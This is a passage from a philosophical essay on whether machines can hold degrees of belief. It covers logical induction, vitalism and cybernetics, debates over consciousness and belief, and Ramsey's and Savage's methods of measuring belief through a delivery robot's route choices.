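- It is odd. Half of all numbers are even, and none of the even ones near 8,000 are prime, so the probability doubles to 0.22.
- It isn't a multiple of 3, which removes a third of the remaining candidates and raises the probability to 0.33.
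- It isn't a multiple of 5, which raises it to 0.42.

The program goes on to try 7, 11, 13 and so on. After it has tried every prime up to 79 without finding a factor, it has good reason to assign a probability close to 1 to 8,051 being prime. Then it tries 83 and finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, so the probability falls to 0.

The program received no new information from outside, and 8,051 was composite all along. Its early confidence was still reasonable, because most numbers near 8,000 that survive so many tests are prime.

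### A market in mathematical sentences

The weaker axiom defines what a reasoner may do before it finds a proof, but gives hardly any guidance on what it should do. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that outputs a single number. Until it runs the program, a reasoner might be 100% confident that the output is 0 and also 100% confident that it is 1. It would then correct itself, but it should have noticed much sooner that the two claims can't both be true.

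Their solution, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market:

1. Each day, a separate process publishes a longer list of theorems. On day *n*, for instance, it might list every theorem of basic arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
2. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 0.75.
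3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a program that examines the prices so far and places orders. Its computing time on day *n* can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as n² or n¹⁰, which excludes anything that grows like 2ⁿ.
4. The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true. To allow for this, the authors value them in every way that the theorems published so far leave open. A trader "exploits" the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor, on any day, but have no upper limit.

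The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this limited kind can exploit its prices.

*Logical Induction* gives a simple example of how a trader can exploit a reasoner. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on the published list on day 100, the trader has spent at most $50 by then. From that day on, each 50-cent share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day for ever. The reasoner has to raise the price to avoid this.

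A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms imply that at least one of two sentences is true but don't settle which. If the reasoner prices them at 20 cents and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares in each for a total of $5. Once the list includes the theorem that one or the other is true, the shares are worth at least $10. This is a Dutch book, like the one against Ben, except that the bookmaker has limited time to think.

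That limit matters because the classic Dutch book argument allows the bookmaker to know any logical fact, so only a logically omniscient reasoner would be safe from him, and nobody can build such a reasoner. A logical inductor only has to withstand traders with limited computing time, and "Logical Induction" proves that a computer program can do this.

The program lists all the permitted traders, gives each one a budget and combines them into one trader, with less weight on those further down the list. Each day it adds more traders, then looks for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. If a trader would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60 cents, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. If any trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader's profits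 would grow without limit, which the daily choice of prices prevents.

The logical inductor uses no randomness, but its probabilities behave much as one would want from a careful mathematician who hasn't finished thinking. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "the *n*th digit is a 7" when *n* is large. It can also learn patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it always will. After enough examples, the logical inductor becomes confident that the next output will be one of these, long before anyone could finish running the slow program to check.

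*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve qualities one might want in such a reasoner, including calibration and a reluctance to be certain without proof. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors only to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten qualities followed. This is good evidence that the market condition captures something important about reasoning.

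Logical induction is not a practical method. The paper "Logical Induction" doesn't calculate the program's running time, which depends on details such as the order in which the program lists the traders. The program has to simulate a growing number of traders every day, and most of its guarantees concern what happens eventually, so they don't ensure that its probability for the 87,653rd digit of pi will be sensible on any particular day.

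There is also no general method for calculating how long to wait. Suppose a computer could calculate, for any theorem and any level below $1, a date after which the inductor's price would always be above that level. It could then determine whether any given sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. A sentence with no proof would eventually miss one, because its price settles below $1. But no program can determine, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem. "Logical Induction" calls its own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To answer the argument from determinism, the account only has to show that a deterministic process can have well-organised probabilities for claims that logic has already settled.

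### Would randomness help?

None of these machines needed randomness to be uncertain, and randomness alone isn't enough to make a machine uncertain. The Geiger-counter machine has a source of randomness, but it doesn't judge how likely rain is, because it prints "rain" whatever the weather.

Randomness can make a machine's answers worse. Suppose two red balls have been drawn, the probability of urn A is now 0.8, and the urn machine has to name the urn. If it always answers "A" in such cases, it will be right about 80% of the time. If it answers "A" at random 80% of the time and "B" the other 20% to express its uncertainty, it will be right in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.

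Randomness can still be useful. One standard test for large primes uses randomly chosen numbers to check for signs that a number is composite. If an odd number is composite, each random choice has at most a one in four chance of missing this, so the chance that ten independent choices all miss it is less than one in a million. This is the physical probability that the test will miss a composite number, but the machine's degree of belief that the number is prime should also depend on how common primes are among numbers of that size.

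### Can a chooser predict its own choice?

Suppose Anna is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both held that, while she is deciding, she can't have a degree of belief that she will take it. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, neither a person nor a machine can have subjective probabilities about what it will choose while it is still deciding.

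One argument for this view is that Anna doesn't need such a probability to make her decision. To choose well, she has to compare how things are likely to go if she takes the umbrella with how they are likely to go if she leaves it. That comparison requires a probability for rain, but not a probability that she will take the umbrella.

Bets on her own choice also give strange results. If a ticket returns £1 when she takes the umbrella, she can make sure of winning by taking the umbrella. So if she doesn't much mind either way, she should be willing to pay almost £1 for the ticket. The same is true of a ticket that returns £1 when she leaves the umbrella. On de Finetti's definition, she would be nearly certain both that she will take the umbrella and that she won't.

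Levi also worried that Anna would have nothing left to decide if she were certain what she would choose. If she knows that taking the umbrella is best, and knows that she will do what is best, then she is certain that she will take it and no longer regards leaving it as a real possibility.

The betting argument is the weakest of these. A bet on sleeping well has the same fault, but people still have opinions about how well they will sleep. And a probability that is useless for one choice may be useful for another. If Ben calls to ask whether he should bring a spare umbrella, Anna can tell him that she will probably have hers, even though she is still making up her mind.

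Levi's worry about certainty applies only once Anna has worked out which option is best. Before that, she is in the same position as the program halfway through testing 8,051. A deterministic machine can be in this position too. Its program and input determine its choice, but often the quickest way for it to find out what it will choose is to finish choosing. Until then, it could base a probability on its past choices or on how the options compare so far.

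A machine has difficulty predicting its own choice when the choice depends on the prediction. Suppose a machine takes an umbrella if, and only if, its probability of taking one is below 0.8. Any confident prediction it makes about the umbrella, either way, will be wrong. *Logical Induction* considers a similar puzzle about a friend with a brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". For a series of claims like this about its own probabilities, a logical inductor's probabilities approach 80%. So probabilities can be stable even when they are about themselves. But a logical inductor doesn't make choices, so this result doesn't show that a machine could use such probabilities while deciding what to do.

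Even if Levi and Spohn are right, their restriction applies equally to people and machines, and it covers only the choice the chooser is making. A machine deciding whether to take an umbrella could still have a degree of belief that it will rain.

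## Does belief require life or feeling?

A machine can follow exact rules, run deterministically and still produce estimates of its own. But it isn't alive, and every undisputed believer so far has been. That may be an accident of history, since until recently nothing lifeless did anything complicated enough for people to ask whether it had beliefs. Vitalists, however, held that living things work by a principle that no physical mechanism has.

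### The case for a vital principle

Some of the best evidence for vitalism came from Hans Driesch, a German embryologist who experimented on sea urchin eggs in the 1890s. He let a fertilised egg divide into two cells, then shook them apart. If the egg were a machine, with one part for building the left side and another for the right, each cell should have grown into half an animal. Instead, each could grow into a whole, smaller larva. A machine such as a clock can't be cut in half to make two smaller working ones, so Driesch concluded that something non-physical, which he called entelechy, guides an embryo towards its complete form.

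The French philosopher Henri Bergson started from a contrast between time in physics and time in biology, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener summarised in *Cybernetics* (1948). Time in physics can run in either direction and never brings anything new, while time in biology runs only forwards and always brings something new. The planets in a film played backwards would still obey Newton's laws, but birth is not death in reverse. Bergson called the creative force behind evolution the *élan vital*.

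Concluding from this that machines can't have beliefs requires two further premises, that only living things have beliefs and that life depends on something no machine can have. Driesch and Bergson offered support for the second.

Driesch's result doesn't require entelechy, though. Each of the two cells has a full set of genes, and signals from neighbouring cells affect how it uses them. A cell that loses its neighbour also loses the signals that would have limited it to forming half the embryo. Driesch was right that a clock can't make up for missing parts in this way, but some machines can. Suppose ten computers each hold a complete program for forecasting a country's weather, and each handles a tenth of the map because it detects nine others. If someone disconnects five of them, the rest can handle a fifth each and still produce a whole forecast, though more slowly.

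### Purpose as feedback

An embryo seems to aim at its finished form, and aims were among the main things vitalists thought no mechanism could have. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) explained how a machine could have an aim. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

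Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful if one could interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final state in which the object stands in some definite relation to something else. Many machines don't qualify. A clock, for example, serves its owner's purposes, but its hands don't move towards any particular final position. A target-seeking torpedo does qualify, because signals from the target correct its course whenever it strays, a process called negative feedback.

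If the torpedo is pointing 10 degrees to the right of its target and turns back by half of its error at each step, the error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and so on. If it turns back by two and a half times its error instead, it swings to 15 degrees on the left, then 22.5 on the right, and it misses. The paper notes that some patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, move in much the same way. When one of these patients lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in deliberate movement.

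Scientists distrusted the idea of purpose because it seemed to make a later event, such as a torpedo hitting its target, the cause of an earlier one. A torpedo guided by feedback changes course in response to its present error, so no future event has to cause anything. A fully deterministic machine can therefore have a purpose in this sense.

Some purposeful behaviour involves prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's. Rosenblueth and colleagues found predictive and non-predictive behaviour in both animals and machines, and so far no qualitative difference that would require separate methods for studying the two. They also found large differences in construction. For example, a television receiver of the time scanned a picture point by point, at about 20 million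 per second, while a human eye takes in the whole scene at once with about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods.

Feedback isn't enough for belief. Anna can search the whole house for keys that are in her car. No signal from the keys corrects her course, so her mistaken idea of where they are must be guiding her. A simple target-seeking torpedo has nothing like this idea. An anti-aircraft predictor comes closer, because its forecast of the aircraft's position can be wrong if the pilot turns.

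Wiener used the same machines to answer Bergson. They receive messages, store them, act on them, and can change their own rules based on past data, all in one direction in time. Their theory is also statistical, because a designer needs a machine that handles a range of inputs. Wiener compared this with meteorology. All the weather stations on earth, he wrote, would not supply a billionth of the data needed to describe the atmosphere exactly, so a forecaster can predict only a distribution of probabilities. He concluded that modern machines exist in the same kind of time as living things, and he placed the whole dispute in "the limbo of badly posed questions".

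Bergson's followers could fairly reply that he meant more by novelty than a direction in time, since a melting ice cube is irreversible too and nobody would call it creative. They would then have to explain what else he meant, and why a machine that changes its own rules doesn't have it. Calling it *élan vital* doesn't explain it. Biologists eventually gave up vitalism because they kept finding explanations of living things that didn't need it.

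The remaining premise is that only living things have beliefs. Someone can accept that a sea urchin is entirely physical and still think that only creatures like us, with feelings, can believe anything.

### A sonnet and a tired robot

In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester brain surgeon, said he would not accept that a machine was the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Yet in *The Mind and the Computing Machine* (1949), the notes of a philosophy seminar held that October, he admits that the respiratory system is mechanical. At the same seminar, the mathematician Max Newman said that logic couldn't settle the problem of mind and machine. He thought the case against machines rested on a belief that they could do nothing radically new, and that people should investigate this belief by experiment.

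According to Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, Jefferson's lecture inspired Alan Turing's 1950 reply. Turing pointed out that if you must feel a machine's thoughts to know that it thinks, you must also feel another person's thoughts to know that he does. We don't apply this standard to each other. An examiner finds out whether a student understands a poem or has only memorised it by asking him questions, such as whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". Turing thought that a machine that gave consistently good answers deserved the same treatment.

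This is a strong reply if the question is how we could tell. But Jefferson also had a view about what thinking is, and the lack of a direct test doesn't refute it. One reason to credit other people with feelings is that they have bodies and brains like ours, and that reason doesn't apply to machines. A weakness of Jefferson's view is that most of his examples were emotions, such as grief when a valve fuses, and it isn't obvious why a forecaster would need any of them to think rain unlikely.

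Ten years later, the American philosopher Paul Ziff argued that robots couldn't have feelings because they weren't alive. He said a robot can break down but can't die. He added that a programmer could make a robot act tired after lifting a feather but not after lifting a ton, so we can learn about the programmer from its behaviour, but not about how the robot feels.

J. J. C. Smart replied to Ziff the same year that if Genesis were literally true, Adam and Eve would have been artefacts, yet they would have had feelings. He also thought the line between living things and machines was less clear than Ziff supposed, because a machine could in principle build copies of itself.

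Ziff's point about programming is more interesting for probability. An engineer could program a machine to be 99% sure of rain whenever the sky is clear, and the number would then reflect the engineer's choice rather than the machine's judgement. But a chess program that has learnt its own weights doesn't have this fault, and neither does a machine whose forecasts change sensibly with the weather. Nor does the possibility of reprogramming show that a machine's opinions aren't its own, because a drug or a brain operation might change Anna's opinions, and they are still hers until it does.

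In 1964, Hilary Putnam considered robots whose inner states were related to each other, and to their behaviour, just as ours are. He argued that no fact about them would compel us to say whether they were conscious, so we would have to decide how to extend the word. Refusing to call them conscious because their parts were hard instead of soft seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. Whether a robot is in pain doesn't seem like something we can decide, because the robot either feels pain or doesn't. Putnam's suggestion is more plausible for belief, because once we knew everything a robot's state did and everything the robot felt, there might be no further fact about whether the state was a belief.

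### Good's parity argument

In *Could a Machine Make Probability Judgments?*, Good had already separated feeling from judging. He set androids aside because they would make judgments if humans do, but that reason applied only to judging. He thought whether androids felt pain would be an interesting question for lawyers, moralists and philosophers, even if androids differed from humans only in a hidden stamp, such as "made in Birmingham".

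In 1977 he made the more general point that how a machine could make a judgement is no more puzzling than how a man does. This is a good answer to people whose only objection is that they can't imagine how a lump of metal could have an opinion. They can't explain how a lump of brain has one either, yet they don't doubt that people have opinions.

But two things can be equally puzzling without both being real. For a long time nobody knew how pigeons found their way home. Nobody knew how a stuffed pigeon would do it either, but that was no reason to think stuffed pigeons could. We know that people make judgements, even if we can't fully explain how, but we are still asking whether machines do. So Good's argument doesn't solve the puzzle, but shows that it applies to people too. It also means that anyone who accepts human judgement but rejects machine judgement has to name a relevant difference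 between people and machines.

### Does the brain's biology matter?

The American philosopher John Searle held that specific processes in the brain cause the mind, much as processes in the stomach cause digestion. He called this view biological naturalism. A computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to think.

Searle said that the brain is itself a machine, and that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same relevant causal powers, perhaps even if it were made of something else. His view is therefore not a form of vitalism. He denied only that running the right program is enough for thought, which doesn't rule out a deterministic machine with beliefs.

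Functionalists reply that simulating something sometimes produces the real thing. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, although a simulated storm makes nothing wet. If a state counts as a belief because of its causes and effects, then belief is like addition in this respect, and a machine that simulated it would have real beliefs.

In a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, surgeons replace Anna's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. By the end, she still says that the chance of rain is 30%, still takes the light umbrella and still lowers her number when the forecast improves. Searle could answer that her mind had faded while her behaviour stayed the same. It is clear what that would mean for pain, which would no longer hurt, but much less clear what would be missing from her judgement about rain, since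 everything it used to cause still happens. Anyone who thinks something is missing should say what it is, though the thought experiment doesn't prove that nothing is. Real neurons may also affect each other in so many chemical ways that no chip could replace one.

The British neuroscientist Anil Seth is a prominent defender of a biological view. He argues that the brain's most basic predictions are about the body, whose temperature and chemistry it has to keep within narrow limits, and that conscious experience grows out of this work of staying alive. He also doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, the way engineers separate a program from a computer. He therefore thinks consciousness is unlikely in ordinary digital computers, though he doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

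Seth's argument is about consciousness, which he distinguishes from intelligence. In his theory of perception, the brain combines expectations with evidence from the senses, roughly as the urn machine did with its coloured balls. Most of this happens without awareness, so his argument counts against machines having beliefs only if belief depends on consciousness.

Some other biological views are broader, such as that of the philosopher Evan Thompson, who connects life with meaning in general. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good or bad for it, as sugar is good for a bacterium. On this view, a computer has no concerns of its own, so nothing it processes can mean anything to it. This develops the idea that Anna gets wet if she is wrong about the rain and a computer doesn't.

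Ramsey's theory requires a believer to want things, because otherwise its beliefs would never lead it to choose one action over another. But *Truth and Probability* separates this from the older doctrine that people always pursue pleasure. Ramsey says we might want our own pleasure, other people's, "or anything else whatever", so a believer need not want to survive. A man who no longer cared whether he lived could still think that it was about to rain. Thompson could reply that the man's body still works to keep him alive, and that without such a body he would never have had any opinions. That may be how people come to have opinions, but Thompson would need a further argument to show that nothing could come to have them in another way.

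### Is a degree of belief a feeling?

Whether a machine that never feels anything could be 30% confident of rain depends partly on whether confidence is a feeling. Ramsey considered the idea that the degree of a belief is the intensity of the feeling of conviction that comes with it, and he thought this was "observably false". We hold our firmest beliefs with almost no feeling, because we don't feel strongly about what we take for granted. Anna feels nothing about the floor when she gets out of bed, but she would bet a great deal that it is there. She may feel much more about a job interview that she thinks she has a 50% chance of passing.

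Ramsey preferred to describe a degree of belief, roughly, as how far we are prepared to act on the belief. Bertrand Russell had objected to such accounts on the grounds that many beliefs never lead to action. Ramsey answered that a belief is something that would lead to action in the right circumstances, just as we call arsenic poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if nobody ever does.

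Russell's other, harder objection was that two mental states can't differ only in their effects, because if they were otherwise the same, their effects would be the same too. Ramsey agreed, but said we could talk about the difference in effects without knowing the difference in causes. Physicists did this with electricity. They found that a wire joining zinc and copper plates in acid deflected a nearby compass needle, and they called the current larger when the needle moved further, although they could only guess what a current was. Some feeling might turn out to cause us to act on a belief, but we don't need to know whether it does to say how strong the belief is.

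Ramsey suspected that when we look inwards to find out how confident we are, we are often judging how we would act. He thought that whatever determines our actions may also give us a correct opinion about them without ever becoming conscious. Even if we do detect a feeling, he argued, it would give us the wrong scale, because the natural unit for a feeling is the smallest change a person can notice. The steps from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.5 to 0.6 are equally large in probability, but we have no reason to expect both to contain the same number of noticeable changes. By contrast, a probability of 2/3 has an obvious connection with a willingness to bet at odds of 2 to 1.

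Ramsey's argument about the strength of beliefs is convincing, and it means that a machine doesn't need feelings of different intensities to have beliefs of different degrees. But Ramsey allowed that the difference between believing something and not believing it at all might lie in a feeling. Someone could therefore accept everything he said about degrees and still insist that a thing with no feelings has no beliefs.

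### Does a believer have to be conscious?

Anna keeps her beliefs while she is asleep, but she can call them to mind when she wakes. Some beliefs may be harder to call to mind. Suppose Ben sincerely says that his shop is doing well, but he has stopped ordering stock and moved his savings out of the business. His friends may conclude that deep down he thinks it will fail. They could be wrong. He might only fear that it will fail, or he might sometimes have the thought and push it away.

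Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain have a condition called blindsight. They say that they see nothing in a certain area, but when asked to guess where a light is in that area, they do far better than chance. They have information without the usual experience of seeing. But they seldom use it unless asked, which is a reason to hesitate before calling it belief. The cases of Ben and these patients also cannot show that something that was never conscious could have beliefs, because all of them are conscious people.

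On Searle's view, a machine that could never be conscious might behave as if it had beliefs, but it wouldn't have any. According to his connection principle, an unconscious state can be a belief only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. He argued that beliefs present things in a particular way, so believing that there is water in a glass is different from believing that there is H₂O in it, even though water is H₂O. He held that behaviour and brain activity, described from the outside, couldn't settle which of the two someone believed, and that only a possible conscious thought could.

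Believing that a glass contains water is different from believing that it contains H₂O, but it isn't obvious that only a conscious being can have one belief without the other. Suppose Anna has never learnt what H₂O is. She might pay 99p for a ticket that returns £1 if the glass contains water, but only 50p for one that returns £1 if it contains H₂O. After a chemistry lesson, she would pay 99p for either. A machine could respond to the same offers and lesson in the same way. Searle would say that the machine's behaviour can always be interpreted in other ways, but so can Anna's, so he has to claim that her consciousness determines which interpretation is right, and it is hard to see how it does.

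Uriah Kriegel gives consciousness a similar priority, but his view is more open to machine belief. He holds that only conscious experience has meaning in its own right, and that an unconscious state has a meaning because an ideal interpreter would assign it that meaning. A machine's states could presumably have meaning in the same way. They would be beliefs in a derivative sense, but so would the beliefs Anna has while she is asleep.

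Declan Smithies rejects Searle's argument about meaning because there is good evidence that early stages of vision represent things in ways that nobody could become conscious of. He instead connects belief to consciousness through rationality. Beliefs can be reasonable or unreasonable, whereas the brain's early processing of an image can only be accurate or inaccurate. Smithies thinks consciousness makes this difference, so a creature that could never be conscious might process information but could not believe anything.

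This is a serious challenge to the idea that a machine could have subjective probabilities, because coherence and calibration are supposed to be standards for reasonable opinion. After one red ball, the urn machine gives a probability of 2/3 to urn A. If it had given 0.9, it would have been wrong about what the evidence supported, and we could say so without knowing whether it felt anything. Smithies can answer that a thermometer can also be wrong without being irrational. But a more sophisticated machine could notice that two of its probabilities conflict, trace the conflict to a mistake and revise the one at fault, which no thermometer does. A functionalist would call that being reasonable. Smithies would not, because the machine would have no conscious point of view from which anything could seem reasonable to it.

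## Can degrees of belief be read from what a machine is disposed to do?

Even if we disagree with Smithies and say that a machine believes it will rain, we still have to explain what makes its degree of belief 0.3 and not 0.6. If Ramsey was right that the difference lies in how far the machine is prepared to act on the belief, an experimenter could in principle measure a machine's degrees of belief by finding out what it would choose in various situations.

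Choices also depend on desires, so in 1926 Ramsey needed a theory that connected desires and beliefs. He assumed that people do whatever they think is most likely to get them what they want. According to the theory, when they are unsure, they multiply the value of each outcome by their degree of belief in it, add the results and choose the option with the highest total. Ramsey admitted that psychologists had abandoned this theory, but he thought it was still useful, much as Newtonian mechanics is useful despite being false. Some machines fit the theory better than people do, because engineers build them to maximise an expected value.

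### A robot and a bridge

A delivery robot can take either of two routes. The short route takes 10 minutes if a bridge is open and 40 minutes if it is closed. The long route always takes t minutes. The robot knows these times and chooses the route with the lower expected time. If p is its degree of belief that the bridge is open, the expected time for the short route is

10p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 30p.

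The robot is indifferent between the routes when t = 40 − 30p, which means that p = (40 − t)/30.

An experimenter can now vary t and see which route the robot takes. Suppose it chooses the long route whenever that takes less than 25 minutes, and the short route whenever the long one takes more. It switches at t = 25, so its degree of belief that the bridge is open is (40 − 25)/30 = 1/2. If the robot then receives a report of flooding and switches at t = 34 instead, its degree of belief has fallen to 0.2. The robot doesn't have to bet or say how confident it is.

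*Math for AI safety* (2026) uses an example with two treatments to make the same point, that an agent's choices can reveal its picture of the world if we know what it values. Ramsey's own example in *Truth and Probability* is a traveller at a crossroads. The traveller thinks he knows the way, but sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident he is, the less far he will walk to check. If d is the longest detour he would make, f(d) is what that detour costs him, and r and w are the values of arriving at the right and wrong places, then

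p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

This gives a second way to measure the robot's belief. Suppose the long route takes 30 minutes, and the robot could first climb a hill to look at the bridge. If it doesn't look, it will take the short route, with an expected time of 25 minutes. If it does look, it will take 10 minutes when the bridge is open and 30 when it is closed, an average of 20 minutes plus the time spent on the hill, so it should be willing to spend up to 5 minutes looking. A wrong guess would make the trip 10 minutes longer, so Ramsey's formula gives 1 − 5/10 = 1/2 again.

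If the robot would spend only 2 minutes looking, the formula would give 0.8, and the two measurements would disagree. One explanation is that the robot isn't minimising its expected time. Ramsey expected smaller disagreements even when nothing had gone wrong. He compared a degree of belief to an interval of time, which Einstein had shown has no exact length until someone specifies how to measure it.

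### Separating what it believes from what it wants

The calculation for the robot assumed that every minute matters equally. Suppose instead that it is delivering soup, which cools quickly after about 25 minutes. The robot might then take the long route just to avoid any risk of a 40-minute journey, even if it is fairly confident that the bridge is open. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes the problem as one of untangling what beliefs and desires each contribute to a choice. Ramsey's method for doing this goes as follows:

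1. **Find something that the robot believes to degree 1/2 and doesn't care about.** Ramsey called a proposition "ethically neutral" if its truth makes no difference in itself to how good an outcome is for the chooser. A coin toss will usually do. The experimenter offers a 10-minute journey if the coin lands heads and a 40-minute journey if it lands tails, or the same journeys the other way round. If the robot prefers 10 minutes to 40 but doesn't mind which of these offers it gets, it must believe in heads to degree 1/2.
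2. **Use the coin to build a scale of utility.** Give a 10-minute journey a utility of 1 and a 40-minute journey a utility of 0. If the robot is indifferent between a certain 30 minutes and a toss for 10 or 40, then 30 minutes has a utility of 1/2. If it is also indifferent between a certain 25 minutes and a toss for 10 or 30, then 25 minutes has a utility of 3/4.
3. **Use the scale to measure other beliefs.** If the soup robot switches routes at 25 minutes, then 3/4 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, so its degree of belief that the bridge is open is 3/4.

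*Notes to Frank Ramsey* sets out the algebra for the coin. If p is the robot's degree of belief in heads, and u and v are the utilities of the two journeys, then indifference means that up + v(1 − p) = vp + u(1 − p), which simplifies to (u − v)(2p − 1) = 0. Since the robot prefers one journey to the other, u − v isn't 0, so p must be 1/2.

Both robots switch at 25 minutes, but one believes to degree 1/2 that the bridge is open, and the other believes it to degree 3/4. An experimenter who didn't know about the soup would get the second robot's degree of belief wrong.

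Whether the bridge is open may not be ethically neutral. If the robot also needs the bridge to get home, a 25-minute journey is worth more to it when the bridge is open. Ramsey dealt with such cases by including the state of the bridge in the description of each outcome. But he then had to assume that, for any value, there is a possible outcome with that value in which the bridge is open and another in which it is closed, which requires a lot of imaginary outcomes.

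Ramsey used these definitions and some axioms about preferences to prove that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. One axiom was that if option A is equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. He didn't work out the mathematics in detail, because he thought that would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

### Prices and loaves of bread

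De Finetti used the prices of bets to measure degrees of belief instead. His 1935 Paris lectures on subjective probability were published as *La prévision* (1937). Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, calls de Finetti's definition analogous to Ramsey's. His method is much quicker, because one price gives one degree of belief, but it assumes that twice as much money is worth twice as much to the person betting.

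Ramsey thought betting was "fundamentally sound" as a way of measuring belief, but not exact, because an extra pound is usually worth less to someone who already has a lot of money. Small stakes reduce this problem, but people don't bother with small sums. A machine won't get bored, but it can also ignore small stakes. For example, a robot that rounds every journey time to the nearest minute would ignore a bet with only a few seconds at stake.

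Savage's theory, which he published in 1954, starts from choices among acts. An act, in his sense, assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, illustrates this with a bread distributor who has to place his order the evening before, and who sells less when it rains. His profits are:

| | Order 700 loaves | Order 800 loaves | Order 900 loaves |
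|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |

If every dollar is worth the same to him and q is his degree of belief in rain, his expected profits are $21 for 700 loaves, 24 − 5q dollars for 800 and 26.5 − 9.5q dollars for 900. His best order is 700 loaves if q is above 0.6, 800 if q is between about 0.56 and 0.6, and 900 if q is lower. An order for 800 loaves would therefore place q within a narrow range, but an order for 900 would show only that q is below about 0.56.

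To get an exact number, Savage assumed that the chooser could also compare rain with events as finely divided as we like, such as the outcomes of a long run of coin tosses. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible sequences. We can offer the distributor a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if the tosses match any sequence on a list. If he bets on rain when the list has 614 sequences but on the list when it has 615, his degree of belief in rain is about 0.6. The prize is the same either way, so we don't need to know how much he values it. Savage can therefore measure probabilities before utilities, whereas Ramsey needed a utility scale to measure any degree of belief other than 1/2.

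Suppes objected that the coin has nothing to do with rationality. A patient deciding whether to have major surgery has two options, and he is not irrational just because he hasn't also been offered bets on sequences of coin tosses. Suppes thought most real decisions were like this, and proposed a theory that gives upper and lower limits for a degree of belief instead of an exact value.

Offering a machine more options is easy, but it doesn't guarantee an exact degree of belief. If the robot rounds journey times to the nearest minute, any degree of belief between about 0.48 and 0.52 could make it switch at 25 minutes. Even a complete set of choices might not settle what a machine believes.

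### The choices it never has to make

Suppose the long route always takes 60 minutes. The robot will then take the short route every day, whether it is nearly certain the bridge is open or nearly certain it is closed, because the short route takes only 40 minutes even when the bridge is closed. We could not infer its opinion of the bridge from its record of deliveries. We would also need to know what it would do if the long route took 20 minutes, or 35.

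For this reason, Ramsey defined degrees of belief by dispositions to act rather than actual behaviour. He anticipated the objection that nobody can measure what would happen in imaginary circumstances, and replied that physicists do it all the time. For example, the electric intensity at a point is the force that would act on a unit charge if one were there.

Ramsey also used the comparison with electricity to explain how offering someone a bet can change his opinion, just as putting a real charge at the point can change the field the physicist is trying to measure. If a stranger offers the robot very generous odds on the bridge being open, the robot might reasonably suspect that the stranger knows it is closed.

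Changing the length of the long route can have the same effect. Suppose floods tend to slow the long route and close the bridge. A robot that learns that the long route will take 35 minutes should then become less confident that the bridge is open. The robot therefore has a different opinion at each value of t, although the experimenter thinks she is measuring the same opinion each time. If the robot can raise the barrier itself, a bet on the bridge can also change the outcome, as a bet on sleeping well can.

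Some of these problems are easier to manage with machines than with people. Ramsey gave an alternative definition, in which someone who believes a proposition to degree m/n acts as he would if he had to make the same choice n times and the proposition were true in m of them. He added that the person might have to forget the earlier choices each time. People can't forget on demand, but an engineer can save a robot's state, offer it a choice, restore the saved state and offer it another. She could also make a thousand identical copies of the robot and give each one a different value of t.

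Ramsey also imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty", who could persuade a subject that he could deliver any world he offered. Someone who runs the robot in a simulated city comes fairly close to this, because she can open and close the bridge and decide how long every journey takes.

But if the offer itself is evidence about the bridge, all thousand copies will change their opinions. The experimenter could choose t at random and tell the robot so, but this works only if the robot believes her. If the robot is partly random, it may make different choices from the same saved state, so she would have to look at how often it takes each route.

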